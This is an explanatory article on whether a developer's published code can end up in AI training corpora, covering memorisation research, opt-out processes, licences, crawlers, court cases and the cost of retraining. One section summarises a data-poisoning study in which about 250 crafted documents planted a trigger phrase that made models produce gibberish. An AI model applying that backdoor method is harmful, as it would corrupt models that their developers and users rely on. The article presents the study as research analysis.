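The code datasets took between eight months and a year to appear, while Common Crawl took three days. Web pages can therefore reach a model sooner than repositories can. The newest GitHub code that Nvidia collected for Nemotron 3 Nano was from April 2025, but Nvidia also trained the model on a Common Crawl snapshot from June.

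Almost two years passed between the collection dates of The Stack v2 and v3. If a developer published a project in 2024 and deleted it before the v3 crawl, neither version should contain the original, although someone else's copy may have been included.

Our team published its work in October 2026, after collection had ended for every corpus in the table. Deleting the repository now may well keep the original out of the next version of The Stack. It would not affect forks with five or more stars, mirrors, private crawls, or the copy in Software Heritage, which a future corpus could use as version 2 did. A company that collects code for its own models may have crawled the repository in its first week, and it does not have to publish a dataset or tell anyone.

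### What closed laboratories disclose

The companies with the strongest models reveal much less about their training data than Hugging Face or Nvidia. OpenAI (2026) described the sources for GPT-5.5 in terms that could apply to almost any language model: publicly available information on the internet, information from partners, and information that users or people hired by the company provide or create.

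The EU's AI Act now requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for the names of large public datasets, the provider's crawlers and the websites they crawl.

The summaries show that training data includes code from public sources. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists source code among the kinds of public dataset it uses, says that some of these datasets come from "public repositories", and mentions its crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic tells users that its crawler, ClaudeBot, collects freely accessible web pages, and gives programming languages as an example of their content. Anthropic also uses datasets that other people have made openly available, a description that would fit The Stack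 v3 and thousands of others.

But the summaries don't let a developer find out whether a particular repository was in the training data. AIAL, a research group in Ireland that checks and grades the summaries, found that for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI had named only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and had not given the exact date it stopped collecting data. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic also named only Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for that model describes the company's private third-party datasets only as covering "diverse domains and content types".

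AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) noted in August that most providers do not specify which of Common Crawl's crawls they used. Without that detail, a developer does not know which crawls to search for a page. At that time, no provider had listed the websites that its own crawler visits, although the template calls for them.

More companies have published summaries since then. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 other models that AIAL thinks need one. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models got a B and a C+. The small French company Pleias got an A+ for both, which suggests that the template doesn't prevent companies from writing a good summary.

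Companies have some reasons for being vague. Competitors could use a detailed list to learn which data is worth collecting, and copyright holders could use it as evidence in lawsuits. But as a result, nobody outside these companies knows whether they clone GitHub repositories themselves, use The Stack, buy code from a supplier or do all three. They also don't disclose which licences they accept, how they remove duplicates, or which repositories supply tasks for reinforcement learning.

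The team cannot check whether GPTBot or ClaudeBot has visited its repository, because the repository is on GitHub's servers and only GitHub has the server logs. A developer who runs a website can look for such visits in that site's logs.

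## What can a model get from one published repository?

Suppose the team's repository contains 50,000 tokens of code and documentation and ends up in a corpus the size of The Stack v3, which has about 4.9 trillion tokens. The repository would make up about one part in 98 million of that corpus, and the model would process it only once or a few times during pretraining.

A model can train on a repository without retaining anything that a user could extract. Three abilities are worth testing separately: reproducing the code word for word, knowing that the method exists and how it works, and writing a working implementation. A model that learned nothing about the repository can still write an implementation if someone explains the method in the prompt.

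### Reproducing the code

Researchers usually test memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original text. Early studies found more memorisation in larger models. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), the relationship is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in size adds a similar amount. The survey also cites a study in which the chance of word-for-word reproduction rose by orders of magnitude as sequences grew from 50 to 950 tokens. Longer prompts generally draw out more memorised text, and *Shared Path* (2025) reports this pattern, with a few exceptions, for prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the best-supported finding in this literature is that repetition in the training data increases memorisation.

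Most of these studies examined models that somebody else had already trained, which makes it hard to tell whether a model reproduces a sentence because it saw the sentence often or because the sentence is easy to guess. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by training their own models, with 1 or 8 billion weights, on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the corpus, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

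When a Wikipedia passage appeared four times in the 100-billion-token training corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model gave it a measurably higher probability than it otherwise would have. The model reproduced such passages word for word more often only once they had appeared 16 times. The larger model memorised passages after fewer copies than the smaller one, and both memorised less when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

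Wei and colleagues also varied when they inserted the texts. The finished model had forgotten those inserted only during the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they inserted the texts only during the last quarter than when they spread them evenly.

If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to almost 800 copies in 4.9 trillion. This estimate is too crude to use as a forecast, because leading models have far more than 8 billion weights, but it suggests that a model is unlikely to reproduce the team's repository in full from a single copy.

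Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, ran a similar test on code. They took functions (short named blocks of code) from data used late in the training of four open models, usually 5,000 per dataset. They kept only functions with meaningful logic, such as specific business rules. They gave each model a function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, then had the model write the rest of the function.

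An earlier checkpoint that had not yet trained on this data was given the same prompts, to separate memorisation from good guessing. For between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions, the later model reproduced the code nearly word for word and the earlier one did not.

They also looked for functions that a model had rewritten without changing their behaviour. A coding agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results. By this test, the later models had reproduced the logic of another 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions without closely matching the text. In one case, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model's version had a completely different structure but behaved the same way on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier checkpoint produced something unrelated.

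If the team's repository has 100 functions, these rates suggest that a model might reproduce a handful at most. The real number is probably lower, because the study used data from late in training, when models memorise more, and some of the code had also appeared earlier in training. The comparison between checkpoints is imperfect, because the later one had trained on much more than the tested functions and may have become better at programming.

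A person also needs the right prompt. Someone who can supply the 250 tokens before a function probably has the file already and does not need the model to finish it. The main exceptions are details that nobody could guess, such as a password or a table of unpublished settings.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that licence texts were prominent among the snippets that code models memorised, probably because so many repositories contain them. A model is therefore much more likely to reproduce the team's Apache licence than the team's code. But the study also found some unique code among the memorised snippets, so repetition is not strictly necessary for memorisation.

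In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), an open model called Comma, writing without any prompt, produced 1,767 passages that matched its training data. For 18% of them, the first 50 tokens occurred only once in that data, and for 40% they occurred at least 100 times. These percentages don't measure how likely any particular passage is to come out. Far more text appears once in the data than a hundred times, so a text that appears once can still have a tiny chance of being reproduced.

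Leading commercial models can reproduce code from popular projects. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark made from real bug fixes in open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. But these tasks come from projects such as Django, a tool for building websites that has been popular for years, so the result may not hold for a project with three forks.

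### Knowing that the method exists

A model that can no longer reproduce any of the team's code could still answer questions such as "Which architecture did this team propose, and how do its layers work?" Researchers study this kind of knowledge by inventing facts that occur nowhere else and controlling how often they appear in a model's training data.

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other facts. They inserted each biography between 1 and 256 times into a billion tokens of ordinary web text. Their small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. The share of facts the models could recall rose from 20% at about 10 appearances to 80% at about 100.

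When Lu and Zhang simulated training with 4-bit numbers, which save computing power, facts had to appear about 1.5 times as often for the model to learn them. The model's overall prediction error was only about 2% higher, so a developer who watched only that figure could miss the difference.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which models with 360 million weights answered multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 appearances of a fact in the training data and levelled off near 1,000.

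These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones can learn from less. Wei and colleagues' models trained on 100 billion tokens did slightly better on some test questions after seeing them once. In *LMEnt* (2025), even a model with a billion weights learned some facts that its corpus mentioned only one to ten times. A model can therefore learn a fact it has seen fewer than ten times, though it is unlikely to learn any particular one.

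Research papers are a more realistic test, because their citation counts roughly indicate how often their titles appear in other documents. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 could recall the details of computer-science papers almost word for word once they had about 1,000 citations, but often invented details for less-cited ones. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked three models who wrote particular papers and found fewer errors for highly cited papers in every field. Even for the most cited group, the error rate was 36% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

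*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), which contains questions about papers on language technology, does not show this pattern. Citation counts were almost the same for invented and correct answers. This may be because a model can answer a question about a paper's content from general knowledge of the field, or from clues in the question, but cannot work out a list of authors this way.

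The author lists and birthplaces in these studies are also simpler than an architecture. A model could reproduce the name of the team's method but get the order of its layers wrong. Or it might describe the architecture correctly without having learned about it, if the design combines familiar parts in an obvious way.

### Why 250 documents can be enough for an attack

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It found that about 250 deliberately designed documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. The model otherwise worked normally. The attack succeeded at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents.

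The 250 documents had an effect even though they were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. All of them taught the model the same simple link between one unusual phrase and one kind of output, so each reinforced the others. A small repository would not necessarily have a similar effect, because its files do different things and most of them resemble other code in the model's training data.

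The attack also had an easy goal, since any gibberish would do, while someone who wants the team's architecture needs many details to be right at once. At the average length in the experiment, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens, over eight times the team's whole repository.

A text does not necessarily become harmless as the corpus around it grows. Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus dilutes rare passages, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents mattered and their share of the corpus hardly did. The two experiments measured different things, and neither used code.

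### What multiplies exposure

How often the team's idea appears in a model's training data depends mostly on what other people do with it. Near-deduplication removes many plain copies but keeps texts that express the same idea in different words, and these may be more useful to a model. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition, the larger of these models was better at recalling details when given only the person's name.

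Reimplementations of a method seem to have a similar effect on code. Meeus and colleagues counted how many pieces of code in the training data resembled each function in meaning but not in wording. The average was 83 for functions a model reproduced in behaviour but not in text, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. This is a correlation, and common tasks may simply be easier. But it fits the idea that a model learns the logic from many versions and writes its own.

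A repository's history can also contain many versions of the same code. The Stack takes one snapshot of each project, but some newer corpora include every version of every file. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured this repetition in 306 randomly chosen public repositories, all with at least 200 commits and 10 stars. The typical history contained as much text as 19 copies of the current code, or 89 copies for a group of mature projects. Removing exact duplicates made no difference, because each version differs slightly from the last. Removing near-duplicates reduced the total to about two copies.

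The team's project is only two months old, so it has much less history to repeat. It may matter more that a corpus built from repository histories includes files that the developer has since deleted. If the team removed a file with an ordinary commit in November, the October version could still be in such a corpus. Near-deduplication does not reliably keep the newest version of a file. The widely used program that Chopra tested kept the current version of only about half of all files.

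A model can also learn about a repository from discussions of it. The training data for StarCoder2 also included pull requests (proposed changes and the comments on them) and notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). The training mix in *OctoLong* (2026) includes about 2.3 million samples of GitHub issues and pull-request discussions, 1.9 million pieces of synthetic code, and about 182,000 samples of scientific code from 178 research topics. If someone asks in another project's issue tracker whether to adopt the team's layer, and a maintainer explains how it works, that explanation may enter a corpus without any of the team's code.

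In December 2026, the team's idea would appear in the repository, a paper and perhaps one blog post. So few mentions fall below the range in which Lu and Zhang's models learned most facts. If the architecture works well, there could be 20 reimplementations, ten tutorials and 50 papers describing it within a year. Later models would then probably learn it, even if none had trained on the original repository.

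Deleting the original would not remove any of this material. It might even add to it, since people could write about the deletion and explain what the team had tried to remove.

### Reading the repository without training

A coding agent such as Claude Code can search the web, open files and run commands, so it can use the repository on the day it appears, with no training on it at all. Suppose a stranger asks one to make a small language model cheaper to run. The agent could then:

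1. search for recent work and find the team's repository
2. download it and read the description and the main files
3. install what the code needs and run a small test
4. copy the new layer into the stranger's project, or rewrite it to fit
5. train a small model and compare the result with the old one

The agent reads the code as part of its prompt, so the model does not need to have memorised it in training. A repository of 50,000 tokens fits in the context window of many current models. When the session ends, the stranger has the adapted code and the model's weights are unchanged.

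Agents are good at running code that already works. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have nearly reached the maximum score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the published code of papers known to be reproducible. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports success with social science papers. When the researchers removed identifying details, the agents rarely recognised the paper, so they probably did not rely on memory.

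Research releases are often less tidy than that, so Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on whatever researchers had published. They chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and picked one central result from each. The agent received the paper, links to the released material and a limited amount of GPU time. It succeeded only if its own experiment reproduced the published number within a set tolerance.

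The best of four agents succeeded on 41% of papers with released code, data and weights. For papers with released code but no weights, which is the team's situation, the best agent succeeded on 27%. For papers without released code, where the agent had to write it from the paper, the best result was 15%.

This comparison suggests that published code helps a lot, but it does not prove it, because each group contained different papers and authors who publish everything may also write clearer papers. Human researchers do not always succeed either. In an older project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, replicators reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

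Many of the agents' failures look avoidable. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. The strongest agent got at least a partial result on two thirds of the papers that came with code but no weights.

PaperBench is a harder test, in which agents recreate 20 papers without the authors' code and receive points for each part they get right. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, averaged 29 out of 100 and cost about $33 a paper. Its scores ranged from under 2 on its worst paper to 57 on its best. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a more elaborate system averaged 34 and cost about $12 a paper.

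An agent can also try to rebuild a program by running it and watching what it does. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) looked closely at three tasks of this kind, including a compiler. A single agent passed only about half of the hidden tests. The researchers chose these tasks partly for their difficulty, so the figure is weak evidence about easier programs.

These results probably understate the risk to the team (or the benefit to everyone else). None of the tests used the strongest models available in December 2026, and RECLAIM included no Claude or GPT models. The tests were also harder than the stranger's task, because agents had to match a published number or recreate a whole set of experiments. The stranger only needs a layer that runs and improves the model, and the stranger's agent can copy that layer from the team's code, as the Apache licence allows.

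### How the two routes compare

| | Training on the repository | An agent reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years | The same day |
| Completeness | From a single copy, usually fragments or nothing | Every file, exactly as published |
| Who benefits | Potentially every user of the model, even one who has never heard of the team | Someone whose agent finds the repository |
| Deletion beforehand | Keeps the original out, unless the crawler uses an archive or another copy | Stops the agent, unless it finds another copy |
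| Deletion afterwards | Does not change the trained model | Does not change the code that the agent has saved or adapted |

For a small, recent project, an agent is a greater concern than training because it gets the exact code immediately, while a model trained on a single copy will probably remember little of it.

The two routes can also help each other. A model that has retained only the architecture's name can search for it and read the rest. Agents can also turn one repository into many texts for later models to learn from. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that coding agents were ubiquitous in a sample of newly created GitHub projects and built many of them almost entirely. If some agents adapt the team's layer, the next crawl may collect several new versions of it.

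Deleting a repository hinders an agent more than it hinders a model that has already trained on the code, because the agent needs a copy it can still reach. But a dead link may be less of an obstacle to an agent than to a person, who might give up after a minute. If someone asks it to look, an agent can check the three forks, Software Heritage and a few mirrors for very little money.

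## Can published code be kept out of training data?

The team can ask dataset maintainers to leave its repository out, but it can't make most of them comply. Apache 2.0 lets anyone copy the code, including for training. The team can also change the licence on new versions or put a traceable marker in the files, and people who run their own websites can block crawlers. Nearly all of these measures affect only future corpora.

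### Opting out of The Stack

BigCode released The Stack on 27 October 2022 and introduced its opt-out process on 15 November, according to BigCode's *Milestones*. A developer first uses an online tool, "Am I in The Stack?", to check whether the dataset contains their code, then opens a public request on GitHub listing the repositories to exclude. The request can also name particular commits or discussions. BigCode checks that the person owns the repositories and removes them from the next version. It keeps a record of the request so that the code stays out of later versions, as BigCode's *Datasets* explains.

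BigCode set up this process voluntarily. A request takes effect only when the next version comes out, and BigCode planned to publish one every three months. Version 1.1 honoured requests made by 15 November 2022, and version 1.2 those made by 9 February 2023. The cutoff for version 1.3 was 29 July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. A developer who asked in March 2023 therefore waited more than three years for a version 1 release without their code. Version 1.3 also dropped the repositories of everyone who no longer had a GitHub account, whether or not they had asked.

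Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model, according to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice. By 3 May 2023, people had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times. Later, a participant in a Hugging Face discussion, *Opt-out form*, counted over 1,700 requests on GitHub and thought BigCode had not acted on the earliest ones.

Version 2 drew more serious complaints. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer called arborelia reported that the checking tool listed their code as removed from version 2.1, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained it. BigCode had also trained StarCoder2 on version 2.0.1. In another complaint with the same title, the owner of an unlicensed website project asked Hugging Face to stop distributing the project's code immediately. Hugging Face replied with a link to the opt-out form. The owner, who had already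 filled it in, objected that anyone could still get the code from an older version.

In *Legal issue(s)*, AverseABFun complained that the first removal request for version 2 had gone unanswered for over a year. That is weak evidence that BigCode ignored the request, because the maintainers can remove a repository without closing the request. They did remove arborelia's code, but only from the newer version.

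### Copies that people have already downloaded

People who download version 1 must agree to replace their copy whenever the maintainers name a newer usable version. If they share the dataset, they have to impose the same terms on whoever receives it. They also give Hugging Face their contact details, so it can email them about updates.

This is more than most datasets offer, but Hugging Face can't see whether a user has replaced the files on a private server. The duty applies to copies of the dataset, and the terms don't mention models already trained on it. A company could therefore update its copy, as the terms require, and keep selling a model trained on the old one.

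Version 3 has weaker terms. Hugging Face removes repositories that have opted out before each new release, but its description of the dataset does not include the duty to update. The collection is distributed under a licence that mainly requires attribution, while the code in it stays under its original licences. At least one other Hugging Face account has re-uploaded version 3, and a request to the maintainers would not change that copy.

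The team's repository is too new to be in version 3. BigCode's opt-out instructions start with checking that the code is in the dataset, so it is unclear whether the team could opt out of the next version in advance.

### Opting out a file that other people also have

An opt-out request applies to specific repositories, but the same file can be in many others. If a stranger copies the team's layer into a popular project, as the Apache licence allows, that project stays in the dataset with the team's file in it, even after the team opts out.

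The developer may not find such a copy. When several permissively licensed repositories contain the same file, version 1 shows only the repository that comes first alphabetically. The team's code could be in the dataset under the stranger's name, and a search for the team's repositories might miss it.

In version 3, the result could depend on the order in which Hugging Face processes the data. Among near-duplicates, the training version normally keeps the file from the repository with the most stars. If the stranger's project has the most stars, removing the team's repository changes nothing. If the team's repository has the most, there are two possibilities:

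- Hugging Face removes the team's repository before choosing which file to keep. The stranger's copy then takes its place.
- Hugging Face chooses the team's file first and removes it afterwards. Both copies are then missing from the training version, but the stranger's is still in the full one.

Hugging Face could extend an opt-out to every copy of a file, because the full dataset already gives each group of near-duplicates a number. But then anyone could put a popular library in their own repository, opt out, and remove every copy of the library from the corpus. Another developer whose project contains a copy of the file may also want the project to stay in, and has a valid licence to the file.

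Joint projects have a similar problem. In July 2026 a contributor to NixOS, a version of Linux, wanted the project's repositories out of The Stack but had no authority to ask on the organisation's behalf. In the discussion, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, another contributor wanted their work to stay in, because models trained on it would be more useful to people who work with NixOS. A third said that the MIT licence lets people use the code "without restriction", and that contributors should object when they choose a licence, not years later.

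Other critics think maintainers should ask first and include only people who agree. A participant in *Opt-out form* wanted a standard file that developers could use to refuse every corpus builder at once, instead of sending each one a separate request. A defender of The Stack answered that other companies train on GitHub secretly and offer no opt-out. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to refuse both The Stack and those companies.

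### Turning crawlers away

Website owners can already publish a file like the one that participant wanted. The file, robots.txt, lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid, and its rules can apply to all crawlers or to particular ones such as GPTBot. It has to be in place before a crawler arrives because it has no effect on pages that someone has already copied.

Crawlers can ignore a site's robots.txt file, which is not legally binding and which AI companies regularly evade, according to Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping*. The site's owner can also block a crawler, so that the server refuses its requests. This works even if the crawler ignores robots.txt, though one that disguises itself as an ordinary visitor may still get through.

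EU law gives these signals more force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving this use. On the public web, they should do so in a machine-readable way, for example with robots.txt. They cannot opt out of Article 3, which separately allows universities and other research organisations to mine works for scientific research.

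The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific but voluntary. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, respecting other common machine-readable reservations, and not bypassing technical barriers such as paywalls. They also agree to give rights holders a contact for complaints.

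A provider may not crawl the web itself. Hugging Face, for example, trained its small model SmolLM3 only on public datasets. According to a training data summary published by AIAL (2025), the people who built those datasets had already handled robots.txt and other opt-outs in different ways. A website owner's instruction may therefore have to pass through several companies and datasets before it affects a model.

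None of this gives the team much control over who crawls its repository. GitHub decides what goes in github.com's robots.txt and which crawlers to block, and those decisions don't affect a crawler that takes the code from Software Heritage or a mirror.

A reservation under EU law would also be of little use for code under Apache 2.0. It removes the right to copy under the text-and-data-mining exception, but the licence already permits copying. The reservation would be more useful for a blog post about the architecture that the team published on its own website without an open licence. The team controls robots.txt on that site and can also block crawlers.

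The team could also move future work to another host. In July 2026 the members of Codeberg, a non-profit code host, voted that it should promise never to use its users' code or data to train language models. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) announced the result. The promise does not prevent anyone else from cloning a public Codeberg repository and training on it.

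### What GitHub may do with the code

GitHub can train on the team's repository without relying on Apache 2.0. Under terms in force since 27 April 2026, everyone who posts content on GitHub gives it and its affiliates, including Microsoft, permission to train AI models on that content. A GPL project's owner gives this permission too, in addition to what the GPL allows. People who upload someone else's code can give only the rights they have.

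GitHub's training opt-out covers data from Copilot, its coding assistant, and has no effect on code in public repositories. Since 24 April 2026 the company has trained on the prompts, suggestions and code snippets of people who use the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot, unless they opt out. It does not do so for Copilot Business and Enterprise customers, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

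| Material | May GitHub train on it? | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a public repository | Yes | Not through the Copilot setting |
| Code stored in a private repository | No | Not needed |
| Code from a private repository that a Copilot Pro user includes in a prompt | Yes | Yes, in the user's settings |
| Prompts and suggestions in Copilot Business or Enterprise | No | Not needed |

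The rule on prompts matters if the team has better training settings that it has not published. Those settings are safe from training while they sit in a private repository, but a team member with Copilot Pro could send them to GitHub by asking Copilot for help with the file. Each Copilot user also makes their own choice about sharing, so if a stranger opens a copy of the team's public code in Copilot Free, only the stranger can opt out of sharing that session.

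GitHub's permission ends when the owner removes the content, "unless other Users have forked it". Three people have forked the team's repository, so deleting it may not end the permission. GitHub's terms also do not restrict lawful use of public repositories by third parties, so they give the team no grounds to object when another company trains on its code.

Under GitHub's terms, a company with at least 700 million monthly users that collects GitHub's public content to train commercial AI gives up the right to stop GitHub from collecting the company's own public data. This protects GitHub's access to other companies' data, but the developers who wrote the code get nothing from it.

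### What a licence can keep out

A licence affects a training corpus only if the people who build the corpus check licences, and they don't all apply the same rules. The first version of The Stack excluded repositories in which its software found no licence, about 81% of those the software had to search, but version 3 keeps unlicensed files.

| What the developer chose | The Stack v1.1 to v1.3 | The Stack v3 | Nvidia's GitHub code | Nvidia's code from web pages |
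|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | In | In | In | Could be in |
| GPL | Out | Out | Out | Could be in |
| No licence | Out | In | Should be out | Could be in |
| Home-made "no AI training" terms | Probably out | Depends on how the software reads them | Should be out | Could be in |

A developer who writes their own ban on training may not keep their code out of version 3. If the licence detector doesn't recognise the ban, it may treat the project as unlicensed and keep it in the dataset. If the developer has added the ban as a sentence in the MIT licence, the detector may recognise MIT and miss the addition. For this dataset, the ordinary GPL is a safer way to keep code out than a custom ban.

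The team could take advantage of this in the next crawl, which will probably use the latest commit again. If the team puts its new version under the GPL before then, a pipeline like version 3's should exclude the whole repository, including files unchanged since October. But a copy of the October version could still enter the corpus under Apache 2.0 if it is popular enough.

Permissive licences have conditions too. Cirr complained in *Legal issue(s)* that version 2 included MIT and Apache code without the required licence texts. The Stack v3 records each file's original repository, commit and detected licences, so a user can look up the terms. The contributor who wanted NixOS removed did not think this was enough, because people who train on the files are unlikely to carry the notices over into the model's answers.

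A ban on training has legal force only if the law requires permission to train. If training is fair use in the United States, developers can train on a copyrighted work without a copyright licence, even if its owner objects. Copyleft also raises the unsettled question of whether a trained model is a derivative of every file in its corpus.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal district court called the use of copyrighted works to train language models "quintessentially transformative", which counts in favour of fair use. The NixOS discussion cites this ruling. But the case was about books, and other courts do not have to follow a district court's decision.

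### Doe v. GitHub

The best-known lawsuit over training on open-source code has not settled the question. In 2022 several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, alleging that the tools sometimes reproduced their code without the authors' names, copyright notices and licence terms. After two rounds of dismissals, one claim under the DMCA and two for breach of contract remained.

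The DMCA claim was brought under section 1202(b), which is separate from the act's rules on takedown notices and prohibits people from intentionally removing or altering information about a work's author, owner or licence. The programmers may have chosen it because of the damages, according to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*. A court can award up to $25,000 for each violation, whereas the article gives the cap for ordinary infringement as $30,000 for each work. If a tool reproduced one programmer's function for 1,000 users and each time counted as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million instead of $30,000.

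On 16 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of this claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). The court found that the programmers had shown enough risk of harm to bring the case, but that Copilot had not removed anything because it had written new code that never contained the notices.

Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) discusses two older cases that help explain the distinction. In one, someone reproduced a photograph after cropping out the photographer's printed credit. In the other, someone photographed a mural from an angle that did not show the artist's signature, and the court held that this alone was not removal.

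The lower court had dismissed the claim because Copilot's output was not identical to the programmers' code. The appeals court rejected that test because it would let a person escape liability by stripping out the notices and changing one word. Instead, it asked whether someone had removed the information from a copy of an existing work. National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* reports that the court contrasted Copilot with a search engine, which retrieves stored copies.

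This reasoning depends heavily on the programmers' own description of Copilot. They explained in their complaint that it learns statistical patterns and predicts the most likely continuation of a prompt. But they also gave examples of "essentially verbatim" output, and a model that has memorised a passage can produce something very close to a stored copy. A plaintiff with better evidence of memorisation might get a different result.

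The court did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. It also refused to consider whether GitHub and OpenAI broke the law by removing notices from code before training on it, because the programmers had given up that argument in the lower court. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Finds LLM Coding Agent Outputs Did Not Violate Digital Millenium* (2026) therefore treats the second question as open. The answer could matter to model developers who strip licence notices from the top of files, as at least one training pipeline does.

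The breach of contract claims are still pending in the lower court. They may matter more to open-source developers, since their outcome could show whether a company that trains on code has to follow the conditions in the code's licence.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique code that an author puts in a document so that corpus builders can find and exclude it. The idea became popular with BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models published in 2022. A model that has trained on a test's questions may score well only because it has memorised the answers, so the BIG-bench researchers put a long random string in their files and asked developers to exclude any text that contained it. Other benchmarks later included the same string in their own files so that a filter for BIG-bench would catch them too.

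Developers are free to ignore the string, and it seems to have worked poorly. Users have found that several models can reproduce it, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and, from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's public statements suggest that it filters for canary strings, so it is unclear how Opus 4.5 learned this one.

Google deliberately chose not to filter out pages containing the shared string that marks benchmark data, as Dave Orr, who works there, has confirmed. It searches for the text of the benchmark questions instead. Google argues that this catches a question even when someone has copied it to another page without the string. But a search for known questions can miss a small benchmark that Google has never heard of, while a filter for the string would catch it. A developer could easily use both methods.

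If a model reproduces the string without looking it up, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. The string has 32 hexadecimal characters, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations, so a model would not produce the right one by chance. But the text may not have been the benchmark itself, because blog posts and forum discussions about testing models also contain the string.

A model's failure to reproduce a string proves much less. Models rarely memorise a passage that appears only once in the training data, so a document can be in the corpus even if the model never reproduces its string.

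The team could put its own random string in the repository, though corpus builders would have no reason to filter for it. The string would be more useful for detecting training, but only if many copies of it ended up in the corpus. The program that removes passwords from The Stack might also mistake it for an access key and delete it. If a model reproduced a string the team added in December, its training data must have included something copied from the repository after that addition, because the forks and clones from October would not contain it.

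## Can a trained model be made to forget the code?

If a company trains a model on the team's repository and then agrees to delete the repository from its corpus, the deletion will not change the model's behaviour. A model uses its corpus only during training and runs on its weights alone afterwards.

The company can't subtract what the repository added either, because the training program calculates each adjustment from the weights the previous one left. Even if the company had recorded the adjustment for the batch containing the repository, subtracting it wouldn't be enough, since every later adjustment would also have been slightly different without that batch.

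### Training again without the code

The surest way to remove the repository's influence is to start from random weights and train a new model on a corpus that doesn't contain it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for every weight and every token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Engineers usually call the weights parameters, so the rule is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

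For a model with 70 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is realistic for an H100, the job would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or 18 days on 10,000 GPUs, and cost about $20 million at the Nebius list price. These estimates exclude the later stages of training.

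By the same formula, the original run used 2.1 × 10^16 operations on the team's 50,000 tokens, or 53 seconds on one GPU. No developer would pay $20 million to undo 53 seconds of training, especially when the licence allowed that training. If another request arrived a week after the new model was finished, the company would have to retrain the model again.

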